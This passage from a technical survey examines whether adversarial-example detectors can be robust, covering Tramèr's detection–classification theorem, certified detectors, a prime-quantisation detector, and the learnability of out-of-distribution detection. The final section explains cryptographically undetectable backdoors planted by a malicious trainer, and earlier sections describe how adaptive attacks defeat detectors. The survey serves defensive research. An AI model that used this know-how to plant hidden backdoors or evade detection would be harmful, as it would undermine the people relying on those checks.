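|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean) | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | 75% | 30% |
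| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | 76% | 30% |

In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues reported good detection on MNIST against changes of up to 8.9 in Euclidean distance. This was clearly impossible, because 8.9 is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8.

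Most of these designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks and, as Tramèr points out, had concluded that the detectors were robust against all attacks. He treats their results as estimates of worst-case performance. Passing the check also doesn't show that a detector is robust. Roth and colleagues' detector, which adds random noise to an image, was one of the two that passed, yet an adaptive attack had already cut its detection rate to zero.

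### The objection about computing time

The new classifier has to search every input within ε/2 of the one it is classifying, which is not feasible for a neural network. One could therefore object that the implied breakthrough is unsurprising, since unlimited computation might produce very robust classifiers anyway.

Tramèr replies that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. Training on adversarial images can already make a network robust on all of its CIFAR-10 training images, but that robustness doesn't fully carry over to new images. The construction uses no data beyond the detector's training data, and it uses extra computing power only when it classifies an input. He doesn't know of a proof that extra computing power can't help, so the theorem gives reason to doubt that a detector is robust but doesn't prove that any particular one fails.

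Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For example, on certain tasks, any classifier that is very accurate on normal inputs must be vulnerable to small changes. The theorem extends this limit to detectors, but with changes twice as large. Proofs that robust classifiers take too long to compute don't extend to detectors, because the theorem's construction is slow.

### Certified detectors

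A certified defence comes with a proof, for each image it covers, that no change up to a given size can succeed. Zhang and colleagues certified a classifier on 39 percent of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. By the converse theorem, a detector could reach 39 percent at 8/255. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a certified detector that reached 37 percent at the same size, and theirs was fast enough to use. At 16/255, their detector reached 32 percent, while the corresponding classifier reached 33 percent at 8/255.

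Detection can therefore come with a guarantee, but this guarantee covered little more than a third of the images at 8/255, on a data set of small pictures. The figures also closely match the theorem's factor of two, which Tramèr takes as further support for his argument. He adds that the theorem is a less useful check on certified defences, because more computation could well improve certification. Given enough time, one could check every point around an image.

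### Attacks outside the theorem

The proof requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, such as a sticker that covers part of an image, is not such a distance. If size means the number of adjoining pixels changed, a patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right can each be small, but applying both produces an image that no single small patch could.

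The theorem doesn't cover jailbreaks in general either. If the distance between two prompts were measured by the number of words changed, the theorem would apply to attacks limited to a few words, but someone writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs far from all normal data, such as pictures of an unfamiliar kind of object. A detector could reject all of those without implying anything about classifiers, so good results on unfamiliar images are not suspicious in the same way.

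*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines a defence without using a measure of distance between inputs. The defender trains a classifier with an error rate of at most ε, then receives a batch of inputs and decides whether to flag it. The defender must accept batches of normal data and, against every attacker with limited computing power, must either flag the batch or misclassify at most a fraction 7ε of its inputs. The attacker therefore has to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong and that the defender can't distinguish from normal ones. Whether a defender can meet this definition depends on the task.

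### The prime-quantisation detector

*Provable Adversarial Detection*, by researchers at Fujitsu, presents what they call the first guarantees for when detection must succeed, although certified detectors already offered a different kind of guarantee. The method compares an image's neighbours in a network's feature space with its neighbours in a secretly rounded copy of the pixels. A small attack should move the image far in feature space but hardly at all in the rounded copy, so the two sets of neighbours should no longer match.

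The rounding uses prime numbers. A pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for each pixel decides whether to round down or up, giving 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the two neighbourhoods with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches up two sets of points and measures how much the distances within one set differ from those within the other:

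GW² = smallest average of (d₁(a, a′) − d₂(b, b′))² over all ways of matching a with b and a′ with b′

If one set has two points 1 unit apart and the other has two points 4 units apart, the distances differ by 3 for half of the ordered pairs and by 0 for the other half, where each point is paired with itself. GW² is therefore (3² + 0²)/2 = 4.5.

The central theorem gives a minimum for an attacked image:

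GW² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ)(γ − D)², if γ > D

Here γ is the gap in feature space between a group of near neighbours and a group of farther ones, θ is the share of neighbours in the farther group, and D is the largest distance between neighbours in the rounded copy. If D is at least as large as γ, the minimum is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- A change of size ε moves the feature vector, on average, by no more than a certain amount proportional to ε.
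- The image keeps the same nearest neighbours after the attack (the bounds on the size of the attacked neighbourhoods need this).
- Average distances in the rounded copy stay within a fixed multiple of a typical distance.

The first assumption only limits how far an attack can move the feature vector, so an attack that barely moves it satisfies the assumption easily. A guarantee of detection needs a minimum movement. The paper's lower bound on γ shrinks as the attack grows, yet in its final theorem the margin grows with ε². The second assumption conflicts with the idea behind the method, which is that an attack moves an image into a new neighbourhood. The bounds also hold only with a certain probability for a given change, while an attacker would look for the worst change.

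The guarantee is also in doubt under the paper's own numbers. Its illustration uses a γ of 3.567. The paper's upper limit on D for a successful attack is at least twice the distance to an image with a different label, plus 2 for the change of label. That distance is never less than 1, so the limit is always at least 4. Putting this limit into the theorem gives a guaranteed minimum of zero. The true D may be smaller, but then the guarantee depends on measuring it.

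The tested detector also differs from the one in the theorems. It feeds six measurements, from local and global neighbourhoods, into a classifier trained on attacked images. The theorems cover only local neighbourhoods and a threshold on a single score. The classifier was roughly 65 to 83 percent accurate with only local or only global measurements, and 97 to 98 percent accurate with both.

### Adaptive tests and Tramèr's check

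The Fujitsu researchers ran two adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew the whole design except the secret bits, and averaged over guesses at their values. One attack tried to keep the image's features close to the original's in both spaces, and the other gave extra weight to the network's feature space. The detector still worked 84 to 90 percent of the time on three data sets.

Stronger attacks than these may be possible. The detector looks for a mismatch between two neighbourhoods and never sees the original image. An attacker who also needs the network to give a wrong answer therefore gains little by keeping its features close to those of the original image, and would do better to reduce the mismatch directly. The researchers did not report a test in which the attacker knew the secret.

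That secret may also hide very little. With pixel values scaled to 10,000, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so the secret bit changes a pixel by at most 0.0036, less than one of its 255 brightness steps. Accuracy stayed at about 95.5 percent when the researchers made the rounding much finer. In another comparison, however, evenly spaced rounding lowered accuracy from 94 to 62 percent, which is hard to explain if the rounding has little effect.

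These results can be checked in the same way as those of the 14 older detectors. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255, the detector caught 96.6 percent of adversarial images and was right on 97.7 percent of all images. If half the images were adversarial, the false-positive rate was about 1.1 percent. Allowing 5 percent for the classifier's ordinary mistakes, the robust accuracy with detection would be about 90 percent, which is almost exactly what Tramèr used in a made-up example of a claim to distrust.

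This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem, because the 90 percent comes from fixed attacks and the theorem concerns the worst case. A secret doesn't help in the worst case, since Tramèr counts every altered image that would succeed, including those an attacker could find only by knowing the secret. If the guarantee held for every change of that size, it would imply a classifier far more robust than the best one of 2021, which the paper doesn't claim to have.

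### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Other theorists have studied when a detector can learn to recognise out-of-distribution inputs from normal examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the task learnable if some method, given enough normal examples, comes arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every combination of normal and unfamiliar data under consideration.

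The task is not learnable if normal and unfamiliar inputs can be distributed in any way. Suppose normal inputs lie between 0 and 10 and unfamiliar ones between 8 and 12. Whether to flag an input of 9 depends on how often unfamiliar inputs fall there, and normal examples contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the two kinds of input don't overlap. When they don't overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, so the guarantee may need an impractical number of examples. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

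Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a less pessimistic result by separating two goals. One is to guarantee that a method succeeds with a number of examples the designer can fix in advance, and the other is to guarantee only that it succeeds eventually.

| What the designer can assume | Succeeds eventually | Number of examples fixed in advance |
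|---|---|---|
| Normal and unfamiliar data don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal data fit in a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and one of them has a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, if the normal data fit in a region of limited size |

The guarantee fails in the first row because any finite sample leaves gaps, and unfamiliar data might lie in them, arbitrarily close to the normal examples. This problem disappears if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a fixed distance τ from normal ones. Nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1 can then accept an input if it lies within τ of some normal example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer normal ones as the examples fill the normal region.

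The same rule would stop an attacker if every attack lay more than τ from all normal data. Adversarial examples break that condition in pixel space because they are designed to lie close to normal data. The distance could be larger in feature space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a well-trained network may provide such a separation for unfamiliar data. But an adaptive attacker can search for inputs whose feature vectors lie close to normal ones, so the defender would have to prove that attacks cannot come within τ of normal data.

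### Undetectable backdoors

Some kinds of backdoor detection are provably impossible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking modern encryption. The work concentrates on relatively simple models (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Under the definition behind the result, no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one (Alam and Saalmann, *Backdoors in ML*, 2026). This rules out finding the backdoor by inspecting the model, but it doesn't cover a detector that also sees an input containing the trigger.

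*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies ARC's game, in which the trigger is random, and explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. A defender may still be able to remove an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) investigate this approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*.
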